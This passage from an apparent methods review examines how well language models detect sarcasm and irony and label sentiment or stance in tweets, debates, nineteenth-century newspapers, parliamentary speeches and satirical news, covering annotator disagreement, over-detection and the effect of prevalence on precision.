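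Reducing sarcasm ratings to a yes or no can exaggerate disagreement between readers. The contest also used the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, in which readers rated 7,036 responses for sarcasm on a scale from 1 to 6. To test the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) counted ratings of 4 or more as sarcastic. Under this cutoff, ratings of 3 and 4 become opposite labels, even though they differ by only one point.

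### How far people agree

Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, asked 33 people, most of them academics, to rate 100 short English texts, 25 each for sarcasm, sentiment, emotional intensity and political leaning. The raters agreed least on sarcasm, which they scored from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25 for sarcasm, compared with 0.55 for political leaning, 0.65 for emotional intensity and 0.95 for sentiment. Some of the disagreement about sarcasm must come from the lack of context. One remark meant to be heavily sarcastic, "You've really outdone yourself this time", could also be sincere praise for a good dinner.

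Training and context seem to help. *Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses 690 lines of television dialogue, along with the conversation preceding them. Four trained annotators sorted the sarcastic lines into seven types, such as deadpan, polite and raging. A fifth then agreed with their majority label at a Cohen's kappa of 0.67. It was evidently easier to agree on whether a line was sarcastic than on the type of sarcasm. People agreed on 95% of the sincere lines but only 39% of those with "brooding" sarcasm, which hides frustration behind politeness.

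Disagreement about irony can also cause disagreement about other labels. Zhou (2026), in *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers*, studied *yinyang*, a style of Chinese social-media irony in which the writer voices the mocked view with apparent approval. Coders labelled each statement as toxic, discriminatory or suspected misinformation, so they had to decide what the irony conveyed. Three outside annotators labelled 102 statements, 34 of them ironic. Their majority label agreed closely with the research team's on formal statements (kappa 0.91) but matched it on only 53% of the ironic ones (kappa 0.30).

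On those 34 ironic statements, five models had an error rate of 28% against the team's labels and 52% against the annotators' majority verdict. Any accuracy figure for ironic texts therefore depends heavily on whose reading the researchers treat as correct.

### What models score

Large language models detected sarcasm poorly in early tests. *SarcasmBench* tested eleven of them, along with eight smaller models trained on the task. According to the summary in *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (Schmitt, Schwerk and Lempert, 2026), the large models did worse than the trained ones, although GPT-4 was well ahead of the other large models.

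Newer models have caught up with some of the models trained to detect sarcasm. *SEVADE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares results on four benchmarks that label each text as sarcastic or not. GPT-4o and GPT-5 received no examples, while RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, was trained on part of each dataset. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

| Test set | Texts | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | RoBERTa, trained |
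|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAC-V1, online debate | 320 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| IAC-V2, online debate | 1,042 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| MUStARD, television dialogue | 138 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| SemEval-2018, tweets | 784 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Average | | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

GPT-5 scores only about 0.01 higher on average than a small trained model, and a difference of 0.04 on 138 lines of dialogue could easily be chance. Much of the remaining error may come from the labels.

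Liu and colleagues' system scored higher, averaging 0.78 overall and 0.84 on the tweets. It uses copies of GPT-4o to check the text for different signs of sarcasm, such as exaggeration or a clash with common sense. A small classifier then labels the text based on a summary of their reasoning. *CAF-I* (Liu, Zhou and Hu, 2025) describes an earlier system from the same group, which uses GPT-4o for the final label and averaged 0.76.

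The small classifier in the newer system was trained on labels from the same tweet dataset. When it was trained on debate posts instead, its score on the tweets fell from 0.84 to 0.67, below GPT-5's score with no task-specific training. Part of the 0.84 therefore comes from learning how one group of annotators labels tweets.

Yi and colleagues saw the same pattern in a cross-dataset test of the kind reported in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (2024). Their BERT classifier, trained on general sarcasm in online debates, scored an F1 of 0.80 on that data but 0.30 on tweets labelled by the people who wrote them. The two datasets differ in topic, style and who supplied the labels, so the test can't separate these causes.

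The wording of the question also matters. Yi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash only whether each post was ironic, and their F1 scores averaged 0.45 and 0.48 over six datasets. A longer procedure, with a definition of irony, three differently worded prompts and a vote, raised both models' averages to 0.71.

Naming the type of sarcasm is much harder than detecting it. In the test by Gao and colleagues, which had seven types and a "not sarcastic" label, the best model, Gemini 2.5, reached a macro-F1 of 0.37, while human annotators scored 0.67. GPT-4o labeled 48% of the lines correctly when given no examples, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled 51% correctly. About half the lines are sincere, so a program that always answered "not sarcastic" would have done about as well. A stance study seldom needs the type, but the result is a reason not to split irony into many kinds in a codebook.

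There appear to be no results on these benchmarks for models from late 2026. The newest evidence on irony is Zhou's test of harm labels, which includes GPT-5.5 and suggests that irony still causes errors.

### Sincere texts taken for irony

Some models label almost every text ironic when asked to detect irony. Schmitt and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 tweets from the SemEval-2018 data. With a simple prompt, Gemini labelled nearly every tweet ironic and recognised only 6% of the sincere ones. Its weighted F1 was about 0.41, against about 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini. Prompting Gemini to reason through worked examples raised the share of sincere tweets it recognised to 38%.

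Reasoning made GPT-4o-mini slightly worse at detecting irony. One tweet praised a basketball player and called it "kind of amazing" that Denver had acquired him and a teammate in exchange for a single player. The model correctly labelled this sincere without reasoning steps, but with them it answered "ironic", on the grounds that the surprise could point to a gap between what the players were worth and what Denver had given up. The explanation is wrong but fluent, so a researcher who checks labels by reading the model's justifications could easily accept it.

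Liu and colleagues report that their system, too, mostly errs by calling sincere texts sarcastic, and they analyse one example from an online debate. The post begins, "Do you mean someone who was wrong?" Its writer then recalls asking for an example of Newton finding empirical evidence of God, notes that none came and suspects that none exists. The post is labelled "not sarcastic". The copy of GPT-4o that checked for conflicts of meaning scored it 0.8 out of 1 for sarcasm because the question expressed scepticism. The copy that checked for rhetorical devices also gave 0.8, because it classified the rhetorical question as mockery. A third, which checked whether the language fitted the situation, gave 0.2 on the grounds that people in debates do talk like this, but the system's summary followed the majority.

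This error could be serious in policy texts, where sincere opponents often ask rhetorical questions and express doubt. The man in the debate means what he says, but if a codebook tells the model to reverse the stance of ironic texts, the model will code him as believing that Newton found evidence of God. In the invented table of irony labels, two thirds of the sentences marked ironic were sincere, so reversing every marked sentence could make twice as many stances wrong as it corrected.

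Models make a related mistake with television dialogue. In one scene used by Gao and colleagues, a character has caught his friend in a lie and tells him that his dog must be walking down "Liars' Lane", which he defines as "A lane frequented by liars. Like you, you big liar!" The annotators labelled the line "not sarcastic", but every model labelled it as obnoxious sarcasm. The models also often labelled sincere lines as deadpan sarcasm, which by definition has a flat tone and so leaves few traces in writing.

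A prompt can shift the balance between missing sarcasm and wrongly detecting it. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned step by step, it labelled 9% of sincere lines as sarcastic. When it first had to compare the emotion of the line with that of the situation, the share rose to 34%. The same change improved its accuracy on six of the seven types of sarcasm, including deadpan, where accuracy rose from 33% to 50%. Looser stance prompts have a similar effect, as they lead models to identify more real opponents but also to label others as opponents by mistake.

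The comparison with 33 people gives weaker evidence of over-detection. Six of the eight model variants rated the 25 texts as more sarcastic than people did. GPT-4's average sarcasm rating was 4.36, compared with 3.75 for people. The average over all variants was 3.89, which was not a statistically significant difference from people. Llama-3.1-70B hardly distinguished between the texts. Its ratings averaged 4.11 with a standard deviation of only 0.31, although the texts were meant to range from literal to heavily sarcastic.

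The models agreed with one another about sarcasm no better than people did, with an alpha of 0.25 for each group. Bojić and colleagues ran each model on three consecutive evenings in August 2024 and measured how consistent its ratings were, with 1 meaning perfect consistency. For sarcasm, GPT-3.5 scored 0.84 and GPT-4 only 0.30. Alpha and the consistency score both fall when a rater gives nearly every text the same rating, so they partly reflect the narrow range of the ratings. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes sarcasm as a stumbling block for GPT-4, and people also had difficulty with it on these texts.

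Some reported errors are probably errors in the labels. Yi and colleagues present six posts on which their procedure disagreed with the official label, along with human reviewers' judgements. The reviewers agreed with the label twice and with the model twice, and were unsure about the other two. One post was a "villainous pro tip" about renaming a woman's Bluetooth devices so that she would not forget the writer. The dataset labels it sincere, but the model and the human reviewer both classified it as ironic. The six posts were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate.

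### Ironic texts taken literally

A model can detect irony and still take its meaning too literally. Yi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo restate ironic posts in sincere language and compared the results with the posters' own explanations. One poster wrote, "I think my husband has lost the ability to find the kitchen," meaning that she wanted a cup of tea. The model wrote that her husband seemed to have trouble locating the kitchen. Another wrote, "I see that your team played well today!" to commiserate over a defeat. The model changed "well" to "poorly", which conveys the bad result but leaves out the sympathy.

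On a computed measure of similarity, the model's restatements were consistently closer to the original wording than to the author's meaning. This measure overstates the problem because it also counts shared words. Replacing "well" with "poorly", for example, reverses a claim but changes only one word. In the tea example, the error is clear without the measure because the restatement leaves out the request.

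Working from transcribed speech can also lead models to read sarcasm literally. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (2025), models given only the words missed sarcasm that they could detect with sound or video. Adding sound or video also introduced errors, mostly sincere remarks labelled as sarcastic, apparently because an expressive voice sounded mocking. A researcher who codes parliamentary debates from the written record is therefore likely to miss some irony that was audible in the chamber.

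Written markers of irony can also be local. *The Register Gap* (2026) reports that in Nigerian public discourse, a switch from Standard English into Pidgin can itself signal sarcasm, which benchmarks built from English-only texts do not capture. A model that translates the Pidgin correctly could still miss the signal. Models can also mistake familiar markers for sarcasm. *Commander-GPT* (2025), which examines sarcasm in posts with images, reports that models often take sarcasm literally, but that some treat hashtags as signs of it.

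Zhou's experiment is the best recent test because it compares the same content with and without irony. It tested five models on 300 Chinese statements, each in a formal and an ironic version: GPT-5.5, Kimi-K3, MiMo-V2.5 and two versions of DeepSeek v4. The models' combined error rate, measured against the research team's labels, was 10.9% on formal statements and 23.5% on ironic ones. Most errors replaced a more serious label with a milder one, as one would expect if the models took the apparent approval literally. Irony greatly increased the error rate for group discrimination but had no clear effect on the rate for suspected misinformation.

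Four of the models had error rates of 9% to 19% on formal statements and 20% to 42% on ironic ones, while Kimi-K3 stayed at about 2.7% on both. Zhou's data can't show whether Kimi-K3 handles irony well or gives nearly the same label to everything. In *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions* (2026), six Chinese models, including Qwen3.7-Max, also differed in how they responded to sarcasm. A finding about how one model handles irony may therefore not hold for another.

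The same experiment also found the opposite error. Zhou gave four of the models 80 harmless ironic statements. The models labelled 60% of these harmful, although "benign" was one of the permitted labels. Because the models also underestimated the harm in harmful irony, a single change of threshold could not correct both errors. Zhou wrote the statements with the help of models, so the rates may differ for posts that people write spontaneously.

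Whether models more often over-detect irony or read it literally may depend on the question as well as the text. Most of the evidence for over-detection comes from studies that asked models to look for irony. In Zhou's study, the task was to detect harm. Telling models to judge by intent rather than literal meaning cut four models' error rate on ironic statements from 28.8% to 19.2%, while a general instruction to be careful lowered it by only about two points. Ordinary stance prompts don't mention irony, so they are closer to Zhou's task than to an irony benchmark, and literal readings may therefore be the greater danger in stance coding. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models that were given transcripts missed sarcasm even when asked to look for it.

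### Stance accuracy on sarcastic texts

An irony score can't replace a stance score, because a model may recognise irony but misjudge its target, or miss the irony and still get the stance right. For example, Yi and colleagues' procedure failed to recognise "So much for the Hippocratic oath" as ironic, but a reader who misses the irony can still see that the writer disapproves of a doctor.

Few studies measure stance accuracy separately on sarcastic and sincere texts, and none appears to do so for 2026 models. Most of the older evidence is indirect. *Stance Detection in Web and Social Media* (2020) compared seven models and examined the texts that all seven got wrong. Among the tweets from the 2016 stance contest, these were mostly sarcastic comments and questions. One sarcastic tweet, labelled for stance on the feminist movement, reads "I like girls." This suggests that sarcasm causes errors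 that better models of that generation did not fix, but accuracy on sarcastic tweets cannot be calculated without knowing how many the models got right.

Allaway and McKeown analysed the sarcastic comments in their VAST dataset separately. They report that their 2020 model did substantially better than BERT on these comments and relied less on sentiment cues. Both models are far weaker than current ones, so the result is weak evidence of how large the performance gap between sarcastic and sincere comments would be today.

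Other researchers have trained models to detect sarcasm as a step towards detecting stance. Nkhata, Hong and Gauch (2025) train a model on sarcasm first and stance afterwards, in the hope that the first task will help with the second. In *Laughing at you or with you* (2021), a version of BERT learns to recognise sarcasm in online debates while also learning whether one post agrees with another, disagrees or does neither. A higher overall score from such training would not show that the model had improved on sarcastic texts, because extra training data can also help with sincere ones.

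Zhou's paired design could answer the question directly if the labels were for stance. Researchers would write each position once sincerely and once ironically, confirm with human readers that both versions convey it, and have a model code both without being told which is ironic. The difference in accuracy would show how much irony lowers the model's accuracy on that kind of text. Adding sincere texts with rhetorical questions and open scepticism would also show how often the model mistakes sincerity for irony.

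## Irony and attitude in historical newspapers

The irony tests described so far used recent texts, mostly tweets, online debates and television dialogue. Old newspapers are harder to code. Their journalists wrote for people who followed the politics of the day, often in a style of praise that has since gone out of fashion, and scanning software adds errors to the text. Two studies measured how well language models label attitudes in such newspapers. *Historical Ink* (Cohen, Manrique-Gómez and Manrique, 2025) covered irony and sentiment in the nineteenth-century Latin American press. *Approaches to Analysing Historical Newspapers Using LLMs* (Dobranić, Munda and colleagues, 2026) covered sentiment towards national groups in the Slovene press around 1900. Neither study coded stance, but the errors they found would distort a count of stances too.

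### GPT-4o on the Latin American press

Cohen and colleagues took 2,734 random extracts from Spanish-language newspapers. Three experts gave each extract one of four labels: irony, positive, negative or neutral. An extract labeled as irony has no sentiment label, so the data don't record the writer's attitude to its subject.

The prompt for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, described the text as coming from the nineteenth-century Latin American press. It defined irony as a contradiction between the words and the situation described in the text, the historical reality of the region, or the words' own tone, as shown by capital letters and punctuation. The author also had to intend humour or mockery. Political criticism, exaggeration and poetic language did not count as irony by themselves. The model had to begin its answer with one of the four labels and then explain its choice.

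These exceptions sometimes worked as intended. One extract is a complaint about a railway contract that lets a Mr Cisneros set transport charges at his discretion. GPT-4o labelled it negative, and its output described the criticism as direct and serious, with no intention to mock.

Over the whole set, however, the model did badly. The table shows its scores for each label. The last column is an estimate of how many times the model used each label. It is the experts' count multiplied by recall, which gives the number of correct labels, then divided by precision.

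| Label | Experts' count | Precision | Recall | F1 | GPT-4o's count (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 292 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 970 |
| Negative | 701 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 420 |
| Neutral | 790 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 1,360 |
| Positive | 951 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 15 |

GPT-4o found four fifths of the ironic extracts, but only about a quarter of the extracts it labelled ironic were. It recognised about a dozen of the 951 positive extracts. Its accuracy over the four labels was 0.39, compared with 0.35 for always answering "positive". Merging the three sentiment labels into "not irony" raised its accuracy to 0.72, but always answering "not irony" would have scored 0.89.

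A historian who relied on GPT-4o's labels would get the mood of the press wrong. The experts coded more extracts as positive than negative, by 9 percentage points, whereas GPT-4o coded more as negative, by about 15 points.

### Sincere praise and political mockery

Cohen and colleagues attribute the missing positive labels mainly to a change in style. Writers of the period often used poetic language to praise people and ideas sincerely. Such lavish praise, especially of a politician, would often be ironic today, and GPT-4o tended to read it as ironic. The prompt had named poetic language as an exception, but this general warning did not solve the problem.

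GPT-4o missed about 940 positive extracts but called only about 740 sincere extracts of any kind ironic, so mistaking sincere praise for irony can't explain all the misses. At least 200 positive extracts must have received another wrong label, probably "neutral" in most cases.

The definition of irony may also have caused some disagreement. The paper describes irony in its dataset as including the poetic language of the era, but the prompt told the model not to count poetic language as irony. This mismatch could explain some of the irony that GPT-4o missed, but not the hundreds of sincere extracts it labeled ironic.

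The model could also miss irony that depended on political context. In one Mexican extract, the writer recalls how people once welcomed Porfirio Díaz "with his respect for the law, his pure patriotism, and his famed honesty", and invites readers to see what he can do with the Plan of Tuxtepec, the manifesto of his 1876 revolt against presidential re-election. Díaz dominated Mexican politics for the next 35 years and was president for most of them. Readers who had watched him return to office repeatedly would recognise the praise as mockery. The extract also fits the account of irony as an echo, because the writer repeats an enthusiasm that "we" used to feel and now find foolish.

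GPT-4o missed the irony of this extract in a separate experiment. The researchers had asked it to expand each text and bring out its emotional content to help a second program classify it, but their prompt did not mention irony. They attribute the failure to the model's lack of historical context, since a more emotional version of the praise would not reveal that Díaz broke his promise. Across the dataset, the expansion made little difference. The best F1 for irony rose from 0.53 to 0.57 with four labels and fell from 0.48 to 0.43 with two.

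A sincere tribute and the mockery of Díaz can look almost the same. Making the model more likely to classify praise as ironic would only cause it to misread sincere tributes instead. To tell the two apart, it needs information from outside the extract, such as the newspaper's politics or what the politician had done by the date of publication.

### Training a smaller model

The researchers also trained BERT models, small language models that learn a classification from labelled examples. The best, a version for modern Spanish, had a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.34 and an F1 of 0.48 for irony when the only labels were irony and not irony. It made the opposite error to GPT-4o, missing about two thirds of the ironic texts but seldom labelling a sincere text as ironic.

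To give BERT more irony to learn from, Cohen and colleagues chose 1,034 further extracts from sources that were likely to be ironic. GPT-4o labelled and explained each one, and an expert checked its answers. The expert found 18 extracts unreadable, which left 1,016 to add. After training on the larger dataset, the same version of BERT reached a precision of 0.72, a recall of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.71. (The paper's discussion gives a recall of 0.93, but according to its results table that is the recall for texts without irony.)

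About half of the rise in F1 from 0.48 to 0.71 comes from a change in the test set, though the extra data probably helped too. Irony made up 10.7% of the original dataset and 22.4% of the enlarged one. The model's accuracy of 0.88, combined with its recall on each label, implies that about 22% of the test texts were ironic, so the test set must have changed along with the training set. With the original share of irony, a model with the same recall on each label would have an F1 of about 0.6.

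The new labels are also less independent than the old ones, because the expert saw GPT-4o's label and explanation before deciding. A fluent explanation can make a doubtful label look right, as with the tweet about the basketball trade. Even so, the expert rejected many of the model's labels.

| Label | GPT-4o | After expert review |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | 73.6% | 53.1% |
| Negative | 3.9% | 13.1% |
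| Neutral | 22.6% | 29.1% |
| Positive | 0% | 2.9% |
| Unreadable | – | 1.7% |

An expert who coded the extracts without seeing the model's answers might have disagreed with it more often. The comparison therefore can't show how closely GPT-4o matches independent experts.

### Precision and the rarity of irony

GPT-4o's precision of 0.24 belongs to a collection in which about one extract in ten was ironic. Where irony is rarer, precision will be lower even if the model reads every text equally well. The calculation needs recall, prevalence and the false-positive rate, which here is the share of sincere texts that the model calls ironic:

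precision = recall × prevalence / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of all texts that the model correctly calls ironic. The denominator is that share plus the share of all texts that are sincere but that the model calls ironic. GPT-4o had a recall of 0.80 and correctly classified 71% of the sincere extracts, so its false-positive rate was 0.29. The table applies these rates to 10,000 texts.

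| Prevalence of irony | Ironic texts | Ironic texts found | Sincere texts called ironic | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 160 | 2,842 | 0.05 |
| 10.7% | 1,070 | 856 | 2,590 | 0.25 |
| 53% | 5,300 | 4,240 | 1,363 | 0.76 |

The model's recall and false-positive rate are the same in every row, but it would look useful on a satirical weekly and nearly useless on an ordinary daily. In the daily, a historian would have to read about 19 flagged articles to find one ironic one. To reach a precision of 0.8 there with the same recall, the model could wrongly flag only about 0.4% of sincere texts, instead of 29%.

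The two rates can also change from one source to another. After the expert's review, 53.1% of the extracts that Cohen and colleagues added later were ironic. At its rates on the original dataset, GPT-4o would have called about 56% of these extracts ironic, but it called 73.6% ironic. Even if it found every ironic extract, its precision was at most 0.72, and it must have called more than 40% of the sincere ones ironic. This may be because sincere texts from sources known for irony resemble ironic ones more closely. Whatever the cause, a historian can't assume that a model's error rates on one newspaper hold for another.

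### Hostile coverage in the Slovene press

In the Slovene study, Dobranić and colleagues examined how two political dailies, the Catholic *Slovenec* and the liberal *Slovenski narod*, portrayed groups such as Germans, Czechs and Croats. To test the models, they sampled 400 mentions of these groups from the two dailies and a third newspaper, *Slovenka*. Human coders labelled each mention positive, neutral or negative. Removing mentions that processing errors had made impossible to judge left 371. The models received the sentence containing each mention, with two sentences on either side.

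The researchers tested four fairly small open-weight models. GaMS3-12B, which its developers had adapted to Slovene, had the highest accuracy, at 0.695. Gemma-3-12B scored 0.679, Llama-3.1-8B 0.485 and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 0.253. Always answering "neutral" would have scored 0.774, more than any of them, but would have found no praise or hostility.

The number of times GaMS3 used each label can be calculated from the published precision and recall. It found 33 of the 44 negative mentions (75%). Only 35.1% of its negative labels were correct, so it must have used that label about 94 times.

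| Label | Coded by hand | Labelled by GaMS3 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 40 | 30 | 12 |
| Neutral | 287 | 247 | 212 |
| Negative | 44 | 94 | 33 |

The human coders found almost as much praise as hostility. Net sentiment, calculated the same way as net stance, is −1 point in their coding and −17 points in the model's. A historian using only the model's labels would conclude that these newspapers were far more hostile than the human coders found.

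Dobranić and colleagues then used GaMS3 to label every mention of these groups in the two dailies, and describe the sentiment towards Germans in both as overwhelmingly negative. In the test set, the model labelled 61 of the 327 non-negative mentions (19%) as negative. At that rate, it would label about a fifth of a group's mentions negative even if none of them were hostile. If 12% were hostile, as in the test set, it would label about 25% negative.

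The newspapers may well have been hostile to Germans. Historians have documented the national conflict between Slovenes and Germans in this period, and the researchers quote hostile passages. In one, the writer praises "our brothers, the Croats" for refusing to take orders from German newcomers, so a single sentence is positive towards one group and negative towards another. But the model's count adds less support than it seems to, because a model that labelled every report of a national conflict negative, whatever the writer's attitude, would also match the historians' account.

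Comparing groups is safer than trusting any single percentage only if the model makes the same errors for each group, and the test results suggest that it may not. When a noun named the group, as in "the Germans", GaMS3 found only 10% of the positive mentions. With adjectives, as in "German politics", it found every negative mention, but only 31% of its negative labels were right. The researchers combined nouns and adjectives in each group's total, so the errors would differ between groups if the newspapers used a different mix of nouns and adjectives for each. The Slovene adjective for "Czech" also means "Bohemian", and the researchers suspect that reports of conflict in Bohemia made the coverage of Czechs look more negative.

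### Scanning errors, genres and changed meanings

Before a model can code an old newspaper, optical character recognition software has to turn images of its pages into text, and it can make many mistakes on old type. In *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025), the general-purpose program Tesseract got 21.55% of the characters wrong in eighteenth-century Russian texts, while a program trained on the same material got 1.83% wrong.

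Language models cope with text-recognition errors better than keyword searches do. *Narratives to Numbers* (2025), which measures uncertainty about economic policy in American newspapers from 1800 to 1964, explains that a search misses a word if the software has dropped or changed a letter. A language model can often work out the word from its context. The resulting index has a correlation of only 0.33 with an earlier index for the years that both cover, 1900 to 1964. The methods therefore give different results, but the correlation doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

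In a damaged sentence, the subject is easier to recover than the tone. The prompt for the Latin American newspapers told GPT-4o to look for irony in capital letters and punctuation, but the sample extract that Cohen and colleagues print is entirely in lower case. If a writer had capitalised "Patriot" to mock someone, a text like that would not show it. Badly scanned text also led GPT-4o to make things up. Researchers should therefore let the model answer "unreadable", which the prompt did not allow.

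Scanning errors can also cause a test to overstate how well a model will perform in practice. The 371 Slovene mentions exclude those that the coders could not judge because of processing errors, but a model that labels the whole archive will encounter similar passages. In their separate analysis of themes, Dobranić and colleagues set aside more than 85% of the paragraphs in each newspaper as unclassified, fragmentary or garbled.

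The genre of a text affects its tone too. In the advertisements and announcements of *Slovenec*, references to other nationalities appeared mainly in obituaries. Some Croats received warm praise, such as "excellent Croatian patriot", while Germans appeared in neutral phrases such as "German poet". Obituaries usually praise the dead, so a newspaper that printed more of them could seem friendlier without any change in its politics. Separate totals for news, obituaries and opinion articles would show whether this had happened.

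Words can also change their meaning within a few years. *Rethinking Word Similarity* (2025) traced the word "révolution" through French parliamentary speeches. At the start of the French Revolution it was mostly associated with action by the people, but by 1792 speakers also used it for something the government should lead. A speech in favour of "the revolution" might therefore support a popular uprising in one year and government policy in another. If the codebook gives the target only as "the revolution", the model has no way to distinguish these two positions.

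A text-only model misses some of the political context. In December 1890, the Mexican newspaper *El Hijo del Ahuizote* mocked the Díaz era in a cartoon. A researcher who gives the model only the scanned words from such a page leaves out the picture that readers use to interpret them.

### Newer models on older texts

GPT-4o is more than two years old, and nobody appears to have repeated the Latin American test with a model from 2026. The closest evidence comes from seventeenth-century English books. In *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026) had GPT-5.5 look for irony and six emotions in 200 paragraphs and compared its answers with their own coding. The model's accuracy on the six emotions averaged 0.94. Its macro-F1 was 0.69 overall and lowest for irony, at 0.60.

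The researchers report high accuracy for every category, so the F1 for paragraphs without irony was probably above 0.9. If so, the F1 for irony was below 0.3, because the two scores average 0.60. GPT-5.5 is much more capable than GPT-4o, but this result is no reason to assume that it can reliably recognise irony in old texts.

Johansen and colleagues examine one paragraph that GPT-5.5 misread. It comes from a letter by the royalist Thomas Forde, published in 1660, which looks back on the execution of Charles I. Forde writes that those who most wanted the king dead now wish him alive again, and are ready to engrave the motto "Utinam viveres" (Latin for "if only you were alive") on the statue they threw down. The model labelled the paragraph angry and sad, while the researchers labelled it sad and ironic.

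Forde says the motto once stood on the statue of "the Roman Brutus". According to the Roman historian Suetonius, people wrote it on the statue of Lucius Brutus, who had driven out Rome's kings. Forde therefore imagines the enemies of an English king honouring him with words once addressed to an enemy of kings. The model saw only the paragraph, while the researchers could study the whole book and the author's life, so this is not a fair comparison. But the example shows how much the label can depend on knowledge from outside the text.

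Older style can cause errors even without irony. In another experiment, Johansen and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini rewrite 200 modern texts with known emotions in the English of earlier periods. A trained emotion classifier was right on 82% of the originals, and its accuracy fell sharply as the style became more archaic. The rewriting may have made some of the emotions less clear, so the older style may not explain the whole drop.

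Parliamentary debates offer larger tests of how models code positions over long periods. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2025) had models label passages about migrants as showing solidarity, anti-solidarity, a mixture of the two or neither. With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-5 had a macro-F1 of 0.71 on the original test set and 0.58 on a set from the 1860s to the 1950s. Human coders, each compared with the consensus of the others, also did worse on the older passages, scoring 0.78 on the original set and 0.58 on the older one.

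GPT-5 matched the human coders on the older texts but made different kinds of errors. On passages from 1867 to 1900, the models often answered "none" when the speaker had taken a position, while people more often chose a neighbouring category. Kostikova and colleagues suggest that speakers then tended to express solidarity through legal and constitutional arguments, and that recent debates use more openly evaluative language. A model that recognises only the modern style would miss stances in the older texts, producing a false rise in stance-taking over time.

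The best result comes from a study of speeches in the British House of Commons, *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 coded speeches from 1809 to 2004 as for women's suffrage and political representation, against them, both, or irrelevant. On 300 speeches coded by hand, it was right 83.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. The two human coders had agreed on 79.3% of the speeches, with a kappa of 0.64, before they settled their differences. GPT-5 had a kappa of 0.69.

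Claude's labels, reconstructed in the same way as for the Slovene test, were 93 speeches for, 26 against, 5 both and 176 irrelevant, compared with human totals of 96, 30, 13 and 161. Net stance is +22 points in both sets because the errors largely cancelled out. Claude found only 2 of the 13 speeches with mixed positions.

This task was easier than the Slovene one because Claude is a much larger model, it received up to five speeches before and after the one it was coding, and half of the speeches ran to at least 890 words, which gave speakers room to state their position. Claude was worse at detecting the attitudes behind those positions. Khursheed and colleagues also asked it to identify both openly hostile sexism and the flattering kind, which might praise women's purity while arguing that men should protect them. Claude missed more than half of the cases people found. The study doesn't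 report accuracy on ironic speeches, so Claude's good overall score doesn't show how it would handle a speaker who mocked the suffragettes by pretending to agree with them.

### Satire in present-day news

Modern satirical news has no archaic language or damaged type, so it shows more clearly what the newest models can do. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places and organisations in Romanian news with general tags, then tested whether models could tell satirical sentences from factual ones. On 2,073 ordinary Romanian sentences, GPT-5 mini had a macro-F1 of 0.71 and GPT-6 Luna 0.68.

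The larger GPT models took only a harder test, in which each sentence mixed Romanian with English, German, French or Italian. GPT-5 scored 0.61, slightly above the newer GPT-6.1 Sol (0.59), GPT-6 Astra (0.58) and GPT-6 Sol (0.55). These small differences may be due to chance, because all 391 test sentences are variants of 50 originals. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, scored 0.73 after training on similar sentences.

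Here too, models often labeled factual or sincere text as satirical or ironic. The older Gemma 3 27B labeled 76% of factual sentences satirical, and 98% when the researchers had replaced random words with foreign ones. GPT-5 mini's rate stayed between 26% and 30%, close to the 29% of sincere extracts that GPT-4o labeled ironic in the Latin American newspapers. In a news archive with little satire, most of GPT-5 mini's "satire" labels would be wrong.

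Models do much better when they are given a whole article and told that it is satire. In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) asked models what satirical articles were mocking and how the joke worked. On 100 articles from the Australian site *The Betoota Advocate*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.5 out of 5 for identifying the target and 5.0 for its explanation. Four small open-weight models scored only about 2 for identifying the target. They often repeated an article's invented people and events as fact, even though they had been told it was satire.

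Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, assigned these scores without any reference answers. Three people who rated a sample of the explanations agreed poorly, so the near-perfect 5.0 is weak evidence. They agreed well on the target, which makes the large gap between small and large models on that score more convincing. The test contained no sincere articles, so it doesn't measure whether GPT-5.6 would mislabel them as satire.

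A historian often knows that a newspaper was satirical, and can tell the model. That information would help with the jokes in *El Hijo del Ahuizote*, but the model would still have to judge each article separately. Nearly half of the extracts that Cohen and colleagues chose from sources likely to be ironic contained no irony.

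## Hedged and conditional positions in policy submissions

People who write to a government about a proposed rule usually have a reason to make their wishes plain, but they often want something between adopting the proposal and dropping it. A trade association may back a law if ministers remove one clause. A hospital may ask for an exemption and give no view on the rest. Neither position fits well under the labels "favour", "against" or "none".

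### Courtesies, doubts and conditions

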